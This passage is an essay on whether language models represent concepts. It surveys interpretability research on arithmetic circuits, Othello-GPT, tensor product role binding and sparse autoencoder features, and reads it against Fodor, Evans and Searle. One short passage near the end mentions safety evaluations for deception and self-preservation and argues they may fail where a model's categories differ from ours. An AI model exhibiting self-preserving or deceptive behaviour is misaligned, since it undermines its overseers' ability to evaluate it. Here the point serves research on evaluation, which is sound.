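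In an earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described arithmetic in language models as nothing but tricks. They studied four open models and found that about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the models' arithmetic. They could match 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to whether the first number was even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make 158 the top answer.

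When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or following an algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They could describe a model's activation for a number a with just nine quantities, namely the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods T:

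B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine together give a position on a circle. As a increases, the point goes round all four circles while moving steadily along a line, so its path is a kind of helix. On this account, the model adds by turning through the angle for one number and then the angle for the other, like the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

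| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without full turns | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if activations were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. With an error of up to 10 degrees, an answer of 95 could be read as anything from 93 to 97. Neighbours on the circle with period 10 are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit can still be read as 5. Haiku's two routes divide the task in much the same way, with one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit.

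To test whether the open model GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the activation for the new number with the point on the fitted helix for the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by at most 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real activation for the original number and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it may not capture the model's whole representation of numbers.

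Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find out how the model gets from the helices for a and b to the one for a + b. They suspect that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

which require multiplying something about a by something about b.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's MLP, do much of this step in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 multiply a value read from one number by a value read from the other, as the identity requires.

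Judging by these neurons, the two accounts may describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels. Calling the neurons a bag of heuristics is accurate about the individual parts but leaves out how their outputs combine. Many of them do look like heuristics on their own. Two respond only to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. But the 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on its circle. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, describes this as solving smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, the group with period 5 adds the remainders 1 and 3 and gets 4.

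### Whether tricks about quantities manipulate quantities

The best argument that they do is that Llama also uses these neurons to calculate with months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama is asked "what month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents weekdays and months as circles, which might have let it answer by moving halfway round the circle of months. One neuron responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, which suggests that it is sensitive to the number six rather than to a particular word or digit.

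The researchers also swapped activations between tasks. The model tended to answer "February" when they put the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, and 14, or sometimes 114, when they put the state from "six months after August" into a sum. They found the relevant directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which can produce misleading swaps. But they trained it on each task separately, so the training never rewarded it for making a state from a question about months produce a number. The model forms a sum, a later step takes it as input, and more than one kind of step can use it, so the tricks meet all three parts of the definition of manipulation.

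The case against the model having a concept of quantity starts with how little it can do with the sums it computes. For questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?", it often computes the right sum, 30, and then names the wrong month. In 63% of the swaps from questions it had answered wrongly, the sum it had computed was right. It was also surprisingly bad when asked explicitly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24. Someone who understood numbers would presumably see that both kinds of question pose the same problem. On this view, the neurons respond to remainders and ranges that accompany quantities in familiar cases, and the model doesn't understand what a quantity is.

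The case that the model manipulates concepts seems stronger if the question is only whether it operates on quantities. A method made of tricks can still operate on numbers, as the school method does with a memorised table. The failures matter more to whether the model has a concept of number, which would have to cover far more than small sums. The evidence comes from one model, and Feucht and colleagues didn't test other kinds of question, such as what month is four months before July.

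### What ruling out look-up achieves

Yetman's case for representation in language models relies on behaviour that a look-up table can't explain. One example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "A4, E6, B3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's pieces by trapping it between two of their own. To see whether the model had memorised games, the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on all kinds of games, including those left out. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time.

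In Yetman's other example, a model saw 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were random. The experimenters then rotated the whole system, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, although its training text was unlikely to contain any of the new pairs.

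These results count heavily against a look-up table of complete inputs. But heuristics are a third possibility that the Othello test doesn't exclude, so Yetman's inference that representation is the only serious explanation left is premature. Maha's habit of turning right, for example, isn't a look-up table, and Yetman doesn't count it as a representation of the route either. A rule about three neighbouring squares comes up in thousands of games, so a model could learn it thoroughly from three quarters of the possible games and apply it in the rest.

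Yetman also considers a more flexible kind of table, which groups similar inputs and gives them the same output. Such a table might translate "kitty" as *chaton*, the French for "kitten", because "kitty" shares the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten". Yetman replies that these groups would themselves represent features of the input. Perhaps they would, but the features would be spellings, not cats. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten", so the same table could translate it as *chaton* too. A realist who claims that a model has a concept of a kitten has to show that it groups words by meaning.

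Some sceptics still hold a version of the flexible-table view. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", which lies between pattern matching and reasoning. Kambhampati accepts that the models' results are real, including the solution of a famous open problem in geometry that OpenAI announced in May 2026. No table could have contained that solution, so the retrieval account depends on what kind of similarity the models use. Kambhampati's evidence mostly concerns the reasoning that models write down. In one experiment, replacing correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not harm performance. This is a good reason to distrust the written steps as a record of a model's method, but it doesn't show whether the activations contain orderly variables.

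### The Othello board and its local rules

Othello-GPT's activations provide better evidence. A linear probe can read the whole board from them almost perfectly if it labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports that simple edits to the activations along such probes' directions steered the model almost perfectly to moves that were legal on the edited board. If an edit turns one of the opponent's pieces into the player's own, for example, the model changes which squares it will play on, so it is using the board state to choose its moves.

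Researchers who later examined how the model computes the board state found evidence of many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, although they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm operating alongside them. To take a made-up example, one rule might be that if the last move was C3 and there is a trapped piece at C4, that piece has changed sides. The same situation one column to the right would need another rule. These researchers were less convinced than many people had been that the board state shows the model has a world model of the game.

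But the two findings are compatible. The edits support the claim that the model represents which player's piece is on each square, and the local rules describe how it arrives at that representation. A map of a city would still be a map if someone kept it accurate by applying hundreds of unrelated rules. The local rules do, however, undermine the claim that the model has learned Othello's rule of capture as a single rule.

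Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics can be enough to predict legal moves in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to work for every possible sum. An Othello board has only 64 squares, so a large enough set of local rules could cover every position. There is no largest number, so heuristics that only work up to a certain size must fail on larger numbers.

### Accurate orbits without Newtonian forces

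A model can also predict its training data very well without learning the principle behind them. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer trained on the paths of planets. Newton's law of gravitation says that two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

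Vafa and colleagues' method, which they call an inductive bias probe, gives a trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examines how it extrapolates. Many rules fit a small dataset, so the model's extrapolations show which rules it tends to use. If the orbit model had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have extrapolated using Newton's forces. It predicted orbits very well but did not predict forces well, and when the researchers searched for a formula that described the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law.

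One explanation is that the model could predict orbits without representing forces. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and someone who knows the shape of an orbit can continue it without knowing its cause. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) draws this comparison and sets out to explain why forces failed to emerge even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

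The result shows that we can't infer a concept of force from accurate predictions of orbits, though the model might still represent the planets' positions. Similarly, a model might use an internal representation of Texas to name the state's capital but fail to use it when a new task requires knowing which state a town is in.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues judge claims about representation, like claims about algorithms, by whether they help us predict new cases. Suppose a child can compare two pairs of objects when the objects are shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she represents whether the two faces have the same expression. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect her to succeed with arrows. If she fails, we should conclude that the state we identified represents at best sameness within some limited domain. On this view, the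 difference between a concept and a heuristic is partly how wide a range of cases it covers.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a model's internal variables can predict new cases, using five tasks and mainly Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. The obvious algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The test then works as follows:

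1. Use prompts in dollars that the model answers correctly to find where in its activations it keeps the results of these checks.
2. Give the model a new kind of prompt, such as one with prices in Turkish lira, and record the activations at that place.
3. Insert them into several of the earlier prompts. If the answers change as the algorithm requires, predict that the model answered the new prompt correctly.

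Huang and colleagues compared this test with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the end of the prompt. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the scores for the best version of each method on two tasks:

| Task | Inserted variables | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt |
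|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| The same, with another currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Working out who was given an object | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| The same, with names in another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The probe was the best method for ordinary prices but little better than chance after the currency changed. It had presumably learned patterns that accompany correct answers in dollars. Inserting the variables was the best method in 8 of the 10 settings where the researchers changed the prompts, as one would expect if the model gets new cases right by fitting them into the same algorithm.

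The method works best where researchers already know a plausible algorithm. On ordinary exam questions from many subjects, it did slightly worse than the model's confidence (0.79 versus 0.81). Huang and colleagues also found that some states in early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted correct answers poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. So when two candidate states do equally well in swaps, we have reason to prefer the one that predicts better.

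Addition gives mixed results on this test. When Feucht and colleagues moved Llama's state for sums between questions about months and ordinary sums, the results were as expected if that state is general. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a similar separation in a small transformer trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The model uses the same addition circuit whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or through variables, and a separate part of the network fetches the values.

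*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) found that training could improve how well a model's activations represented remainders, the quantities that the circles encode, while accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. The paper acknowledges that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the number and whether it can apply the method to it. Whichever of these fails, the evidence supports saying that these models operate on quantities within a limited range, much as the child who fails with arrows represents sameness only within a limited domain.

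Larger models may switch between methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) derived a formula for how accuracy should fall as numbers get longer if a model always uses the same method. The formula fitted the errors of Google's Gemini Flash and a DeepSeek model, but those of the larger Gemini Pro were too erratic to fit. When the researchers told Gemini Pro to split the numbers into digits and write out each step, its errors fitted the formula too. This suggests that, without that instruction, Gemini Pro uses different methods for different lengths. Writing out the steps may also let a model apply a small stock of memorised sums to numbers of any length, as the column method does for a schoolchild.

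## What a concept requires beyond a feature

A frog's internal state for worms can represent prey without giving the frog a concept of a worm. So a realist who has shown that some features are representations still has to show that some of them are concepts. Suppose a language model has a feature for dogs that is active on "dog", "Hund" and "poodle", on descriptions of barking and on photographs, and the model uses this feature to answer questions. Whether the model has the concept of a dog depends on what a concept requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

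### Four demands on a dog feature

Under the generality constraint that Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), anyone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G they have an idea of, and that b is F, for every thing b they can think about. For example, someone who can think that the dog is hungry and the man is tired must also be able to think that the dog is tired and the man is hungry. To meet this constraint, the dog feature would have to combine with whatever else the model can represent, including in combinations that never appeared in its training text.

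A concept should also sort things into instances and non-instances. The dog feature should be active for a hairless chihuahua and inactive for a wolf. It can sometimes be wrong, since someone who mistakes a fox for a dog at dusk still has the concept of a dog. But its response to the fox has to count as a mistake rather than as part of what the feature represents. This raises again the difficulty of distinguishing a state that represents Texas and is sometimes wrong from one that represents "Texas or Oklahoma".

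Other philosophers hold that having the concept of a dog partly consists in being ready to infer that a dog is an animal, that it was once a puppy and that it probably barks. If the dog feature has such links, replacing it with a cat feature should change the model's related answers together, much as a single replacement of France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent. Jerry Fodor rejected this requirement. He argued that a concept can have its meaning whatever other concepts its owner has, a view called atomism, and he doubted that anyone could say which inferences are essential. A child who believes that dogs are robots still seems to have a false belief about dogs, rather than a true belief about something else.

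The last requirement is a connection to the world. The earlier doubt about whether a model's states concern things or only what people write about them applies to the dog feature too. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech but could still think about elms, because other speakers connected his word to the trees. The people who wrote a model's training text might similarly connect the model to dogs.

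A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A dog recognises other dogs and has plenty of contact with them, but it probably can't think that a dog is late for work. A language model may do well on inference and poorly on contact. Researchers have studied recombination most closely inside trained models, partly because it is hard to see how a list of numbers could meet that demand.

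### Why a sum of concepts is not enough

On the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, a model's vector for the sentence "dog bites man" would be the sum of its directions for "dog", "bites" and "man". The sum is the same in any order, so "man bites dog" would have the same vector, and the vector alone would not determine who bit whom.

Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a system represents which thing fills which role, such as who bit whom in "the dog bit the man." A transformer can spread its representation of a sentence over the vectors of the sentence's tokens, but it predicts the next token from only one of them. If that prediction depends on who bit whom, that vector has to reflect it somehow.

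A model could have separate features for "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten". The two sentences would then have different vectors, but the model would need a feature for every pair of noun and role, which makes 100,000 features for 10,000 nouns and 10 roles. The two dog features would also have nothing in common, so being able to represent one would not help the model represent the other, which the generality constraint rules out.

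### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into a general challenge to neural networks in 1988. They observed that thought is systematic. For example, we don't meet people who can think that the dog bit the man but can't think that the man bit the dog. A system of symbols explains this easily, because the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement. A neural network could apparently have either thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network turned out to be systematic, that would be because it implemented a symbol system, and the symbols would then explain its thinking.

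Paul Smolensky replied with a way to build structured representations out of vectors, which he called tensor product representations. Each element of a structure, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every entry of f by every entry of r, an operation written f ⊗ r. We then add up the bound pairs:

h = f(dog) ⊗ r(agent) + f(bites) ⊗ r(verb) + f(man) ⊗ r(patient)

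The agent is whoever does the biting, and the patient is whoever gets bitten. To see that this works, leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, and let "dog" be (3, 1), "man" (1, 2), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1):

| | Dog bites man | Man bites dog |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of fillers | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Agent pair | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Patient pair | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) |
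| Sum of bound pairs | (4, 2, 3, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |

A later layer can also recover the agent from the sum by adding the first two numbers and halving the result, then doing the same with the last two. This gives (3, 1), or "dog", for the first sentence and (1, 2), or "man", for the second. The recovery, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A neural network can do it easily because it only requires adding numbers and multiplying them by fixed values.

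Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected the solution in 1990. When someone writes "dog bites man", the word "dog" is part of the sentence on the page. In Smolensky's vector, they argued, the pair containing "dog" is only something a mathematician can extract, so it can't cause anything. They also thought that showing a network could be systematic didn't explain why thinkers always are, since someone could just as well build a network with half the combinations missing.

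### Bound pairs in trained models

For a long time this dispute was about networks that people might design, but researchers can now ask whether ordinary training produces anything like bound pairs.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) was an early study of this question, and its results were mostly discouraging. It tested four older or small models that had only been pretrained, comparing sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with a passive version that means the same ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version that doesn't ("the author saved the lawyer"). People took into account who did what to whom when judging similarity, but the overall similarity of the models' activations depended on grammatical form and not on whether the roles were the same. However, some attention heads reliably tracked the roles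 regardless of the grammar.

Overall similarity is a crude measure because, as the J-space experiments showed, a small component of an activation can have a large effect on the model's behavior. Two papers from August 2026 look for the role structure directly.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, include Smolensky himself. They assume a set of fillers and roles for some task, then fit an equation to the network's activations:

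x̂ = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The fillers, roles, matrix W and offset b are all learned. The researchers then replace the network's activations with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

The first experiments used small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks still produced the whole list correctly after the substitution at least 97% of the time on average, for every task and type of network. The substitution failed when every letter had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum. But the plain sum worked well for networks trained to put the letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order doesn't matter. So the method doesn't find role structure in every network it is applied to.

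The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activations at every layer for the part of the input that varied. With roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal level on all six tasks.

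They also edited single pairs. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the pair that bound "polite" to the object and added one that bound it to the subject. The model then answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%. Editing the activations at a word was usually enough to change which word was present. Moving a word to another role generally required editing the activations at later words too, so the structure seems to be spread along the sentence.

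The experiment most relevant to the generality constraint left some pairs out when fitting the equation. For example, the equation might be fitted to the letter C in every position except third. If the network stored "C in third place" as a single unit, the equation could not predict its vector. The best available method would be to guess which leftover item went in which leftover position, and with three unseen pairs that would be right one time in six. The equation did much better than that for nearly all the networks, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. The networks must therefore combine at least some fillers and roles in a regular way.

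In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the same kind of equation to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", in which any of 77 occupations can be subject or object. It explained over 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models, and over 90% in three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They then calculated probes for the subject and the object from the equation, without training them. These were about as accurate as trained probes, even though the subject and object probes used the same vector for "chef" and differed only in the role they unbound. This is good evidence that "chef" contributes the same thing in either position, which recombination requires.

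The result also suggests how a dictionary of features can mislead. Zhang and McCoy used their equation to construct an SAE with one latent for each pair, such as "actor as subject", and it explained 96% of the variance on average. Each latent would look like a simple unit to someone reading its label, but it was constructed from two parts.

### How far the structure meets the demand

These findings count against Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection. The bound pairs are hard to see in the activations, but subtracting one and adding another changes the answer as the structure predicts. We accept that kind of evidence for the causal role of other features, and there seems to be no reason to treat pairs differently.

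It is less clear that the roles are the right ones. In more complicated sentences, word positions explained the activation at the full stop better than grammatical roles did, so the activation may mostly record word order. When GPT-OSS had to rewrite sentences, edits worked when they followed grammatical structure but mostly failed when they followed only word order. But a grammatical subject isn't always the agent. In "the man was bitten by the dog", the man is the subject and the dog is the agent. Zhang and McCoy come closer to testing who did what with the prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the model has to carry the linguist over from the active sentence to the passive one. Changing the subject with a difference calculated from their equation had almost exactly the same effect as swapping in activations from a real sentence.

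McCoy and colleagues think that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them, a position Smolensky calls limitivism. Besides the edits that failed, they cite an experiment in which a separate network learned to reconstruct complicated sentences from the activation at the full stop. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, it got 71% of sentences exactly right from the model's own activations and 96% from the equation's approximation of them. The structure can't come from the equation alone, because the separate network had learned only from the model's activations. To do better with a cleaner version of the structure, it must have found a rougher version in those activations.

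Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is harder to answer, because systematic representations don't guarantee systematic behaviour. The researchers withheld pairs when fitting the equation, but not when training the models. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have often done badly with familiar words in new positions. In a 2020 study, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network might develop orderly representations for the combinations in its training data and no useful ones for the rest. An older kind of model, word2vec, shows how that could happen. Its vectors satisfy "king" minus "man" plus "woman" ≈ "queen", but the model is just a table of learned vectors, one per word. If "queen" had never appeared in training, the table would have no useful vector for it, however neatly the others were arranged.

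In 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* concluded that language models may behave in strongly systematic ways in some areas without the full generality that the classical view requires. This is hard to test in current models because their training text probably contains every common word in every common role.

Evans's constraint may be too strict. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) reports that models treat a cop as more likely to arrest a thief than the reverse, but that this often depends on particular wordings. It also points out that much of human language is only partly systematic and relies on similarity and analogy. If people's concepts don't recombine without limit either, a model could fail to meet the constraint and still have something close to human concepts.

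### Features as conceptual understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use a different standard, based on the idea that understanding something means grasping connections. They distinguish three levels: concepts connect different appearances of one thing, facts connect concepts, and principles connect facts. A feature can amount to conceptual understanding if it unifies varied inputs, responds specifically to one thing, and plays a causal role in what the model does.

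The inputs that activate a single feature can vary widely. One feature for eyes activates on descriptions in several languages, on the carets in the text face ^_^, and on code that draws eyes. A feature for transit infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. A shared spelling or picture would not easily explain either feature.

Beckmann and Queloz also require that a concept can apply correctly or incorrectly. On one view, it is enough that other people can assess whether the model applies it correctly. On another, the feature must have the function of representing something, a function that training can give it. When the altered Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, it misapplied a concept by either standard. But this doesn't show that the model had any way of treating the application as wrong, which some philosophers would also require.

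This is a reasonable case that the dog feature could meet the demand for sorting and, together with facts that link it to other features, much of the demand for inference. Whether the model can recombine the feature in new ways remains largely open. Beckmann and Queloz say that a model can easily combine directions in systematic ways, but a feature could pass their tests for conceptual understanding without anyone having checked whether the model can bind it to a new role.

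A model usually has many mechanisms for one task and runs them in parallel, with little central control. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one mechanism that starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and another that starts from the name and promotes basketball. In syllogisms, researchers found a mechanism that follows the logical form, but others that respond to plausibility can outweigh it. One model was less likely to accept a valid argument concluding that some apples are institutions than one concluding that all apples are fruits.

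General abilities and memorised material also seem to depend on partly different weights. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components of a model's weights by how much a small change to each one harms the model's predictions, averaged over many inputs. When they removed the components with little average effect, the model became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory. It mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage in the prompt.

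A model could have a concept of a dog and still answer "Are dogs mammals?" from a memorised phrase, so finding a concept in a model doesn't show which of its answers the concept produced. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also use shortcuts, but they think people are distinctive in being able to override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. They therefore think correct answers from a model are a weaker reason to trust it than the same answers from a person would be.

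### Whether features are the parts of meanings

So far the dog feature has been a candidate for a whole concept, but it could instead be part of one, as "unmarried" and "man" might be parts of "bachelor". Jumbly Grindrod asks in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* whether features break meanings down into parts like this. The rival view is holism, which holds that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to suit holism, since they place words with similar meanings close together.

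The discovery of features appears to support the view that word meanings are made of parts. On this view, "king" might be some amount of masculine, royal and leader, and when a child gets a toy lion, the model might replace "ferocious" with "cuddly" in "lion". Grindrod argues by analogy that this view doesn't follow from the fact that an SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical. You could reassemble the words from a stock of shared strips, but the strips wouldn't be parts of what the words mean.

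Fodor had raised another problem for decomposition. If the meaning of "red" consists of "coloured" plus something else, we should be able to say what that other part means on its own. But it would have to pick out all and only red things, so "coloured" would add nothing. Features make this problem worse because they come in degrees, and it is unclear what it would mean for a king to be half as royal.

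Actual features don't look much like ingredients either. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth" from *Moby-Dick*, using the SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer model. Four latents make a noticeable contribution:

| What the latent responds to | Strength, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| "Grow" and its other forms | 45% |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
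| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Verbs to do with the body | 8% |

The latents describe the word's role in the passage quite well, but the one for "grow" supplies nearly all the meaning and is hardly simpler than the word itself. Larger dictionaries don't seem to get any closer to basic meanings. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million latents, far more than there are words to decompose. Training also favors keeping few latents active, which produces strange categories. A dictionary that already has a latent for the name "Lily" may learn another for women's names other than Lily, because then only one of them has to be active at a time.

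Grindrod concludes that features are on the same level as words, as further items in the network of similar meanings. Holism still holds as long as the features are countable. If every point between two features were another feature, there would be no list of items to connect. Grindrod thinks we shouldn't expect a meaning halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning, which seems right. But Llama represents days, years and temperatures along smooth curves, and points between two temperatures surely mean something. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, and these may be more common than the examples suggest.

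If Grindrod is right, the content of the dog feature depends partly on its neighbours, such as wolf, puppy, leash and loyalty, so we can't say what it means in isolation. The more similar those neighbours are in two models, or in a model and a person, the more fully the two would share the concept. This view also allows for concepts whose neighbours are unlike those of anything we have a word for.

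### Features with no human label

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and call these xeno-representations. Researchers could locate such a feature, measure it and show how it affects the output without being able to say what it represents.

One hypothetical example is a feature that is active on a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. "An expectation that turns out wrong" comes close to describing what activates the feature, but it might be responding to something narrower that these cases share and other surprises lack.

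Part of the argument is mathematical. There are only as many finite descriptions as there are whole numbers, but there are more ways than that to divide a continuous space of activations in two, so some divisions have no finite description. A real computer has a finite number of states, but N states can still be divided in 2^N ways, which is over a thousand for ten states. This argument shows very little about models, because nearly all of these divisions are arbitrary and no model uses them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any of them is an empirical question.

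The point about method is more persuasive. Probes need labelled examples, researchers usually judge SAEs by the labels given to their features, and the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders produce their output in words. With such tools, researchers would find mostly familiar concepts even in a model that had many unfamiliar ones.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that recur across contexts and have reproducible effects when changed, but that no label fits well. The last condition is weak evidence by itself. An artefact of the SAE or a mixture of several ordinary features would also be hard to label. A missing label can also mean that nobody has found it yet. The neurons that Llama uses for addition might well have looked like a meaningless assortment to anyone who didn't think of remainders and circles. The lack of a word also doesn't show that people lack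 the concept. English doesn't have separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, as Russian does, but English speakers have no trouble understanding the difference.

A realist should worry that a model's concepts may differ from ours, even if people could understand every one of its features. Suppose the feature labelled "dog" actually responds to any animal that lives with people and answers to its name. Most of the text that activates it is about dogs, so the label looks right, and replacing it with the feature for another animal changes the model's answers as expected. A researcher who trusts the label will wrongly predict that the feature is active on text about a pack of wild dogs, and will mistake its activity on text about a pet parrot for an error. On the realist reading, the model does represent a concept and operate on it, but the researcher has misidentified the concept.

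Unusual cases would help to show whether a feature represents a concept that differs from ours or is just unreliable. If its responses to parrots, wild dogs and stuffed toys follow a consistent pattern, and changing the feature has effects that fit that pattern, the model probably has such a concept. If the responses are haphazard, there may be no single concept.

The same problem affects safety evaluations, which test for behaviours such as deception and self-preservation. Pierucci and colleagues point out that we can correctly describe a model's behaviour as self-preserving even if the variables that produce it group situations differently than we do. An evaluation based on our category could then work well in familiar situations and fail in those where the model's category differs from ours.

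## Whether "as if" descriptions compete with literal ones

A sceptic can accept that models combine fillers with roles, plan rhymes and swap Texas for California, and still hold that they only behave as if they used concepts. On this view, features and superposition show that training gives a model a very complicated internal organisation, and a literal account would describe only that organisation. The sceptic would say we use the word "Texas" because it helps us predict that a certain change to the activations will change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which nobody could work out from the weights by hand.

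Further successful swaps won't persuade this sceptic, since they only confirm that the description is useful. But the sceptic assumes that a useful description can't also be literally true. Whether that is right depends on what "as if" means, and philosophers have used the phrase in several senses.

### Thirsty lawns and convenient fictions

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle uses three sentences about thirst to distinguish claims about intentionality, the property of being about something. Someone who says "I am thirsty" after a day without water describes a real state, which involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intentionality intrinsic. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so he calls its intentionality derived. Someone who calls a dry lawn thirsty is speaking figuratively,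 because the lawn has no intentionality and only behaves as if it did.

Searle argues that anyone who denies the distinction between literal and "as if" descriptions will have to attribute minds to everything, because even a dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and followed a rule to get there.

The stone example shows that regular behaviour isn't enough for intentionality, but it doesn't show that language models belong with stones and lawns. Saying that a stone wants to fall adds nothing to what the law of gravity lets us predict. Saying that a model is using the concept "Texas" does help us predict what it will do, and we can find and replace an internal state that varies with whether Texas is involved. Searle could still call that state's intentionality merely as-if, however many swaps succeeded, because he holds that we can fully understand intentionality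 as something mental only through its relation to consciousness. Readers who don't share that premise need some other reason to group the model with the lawn.

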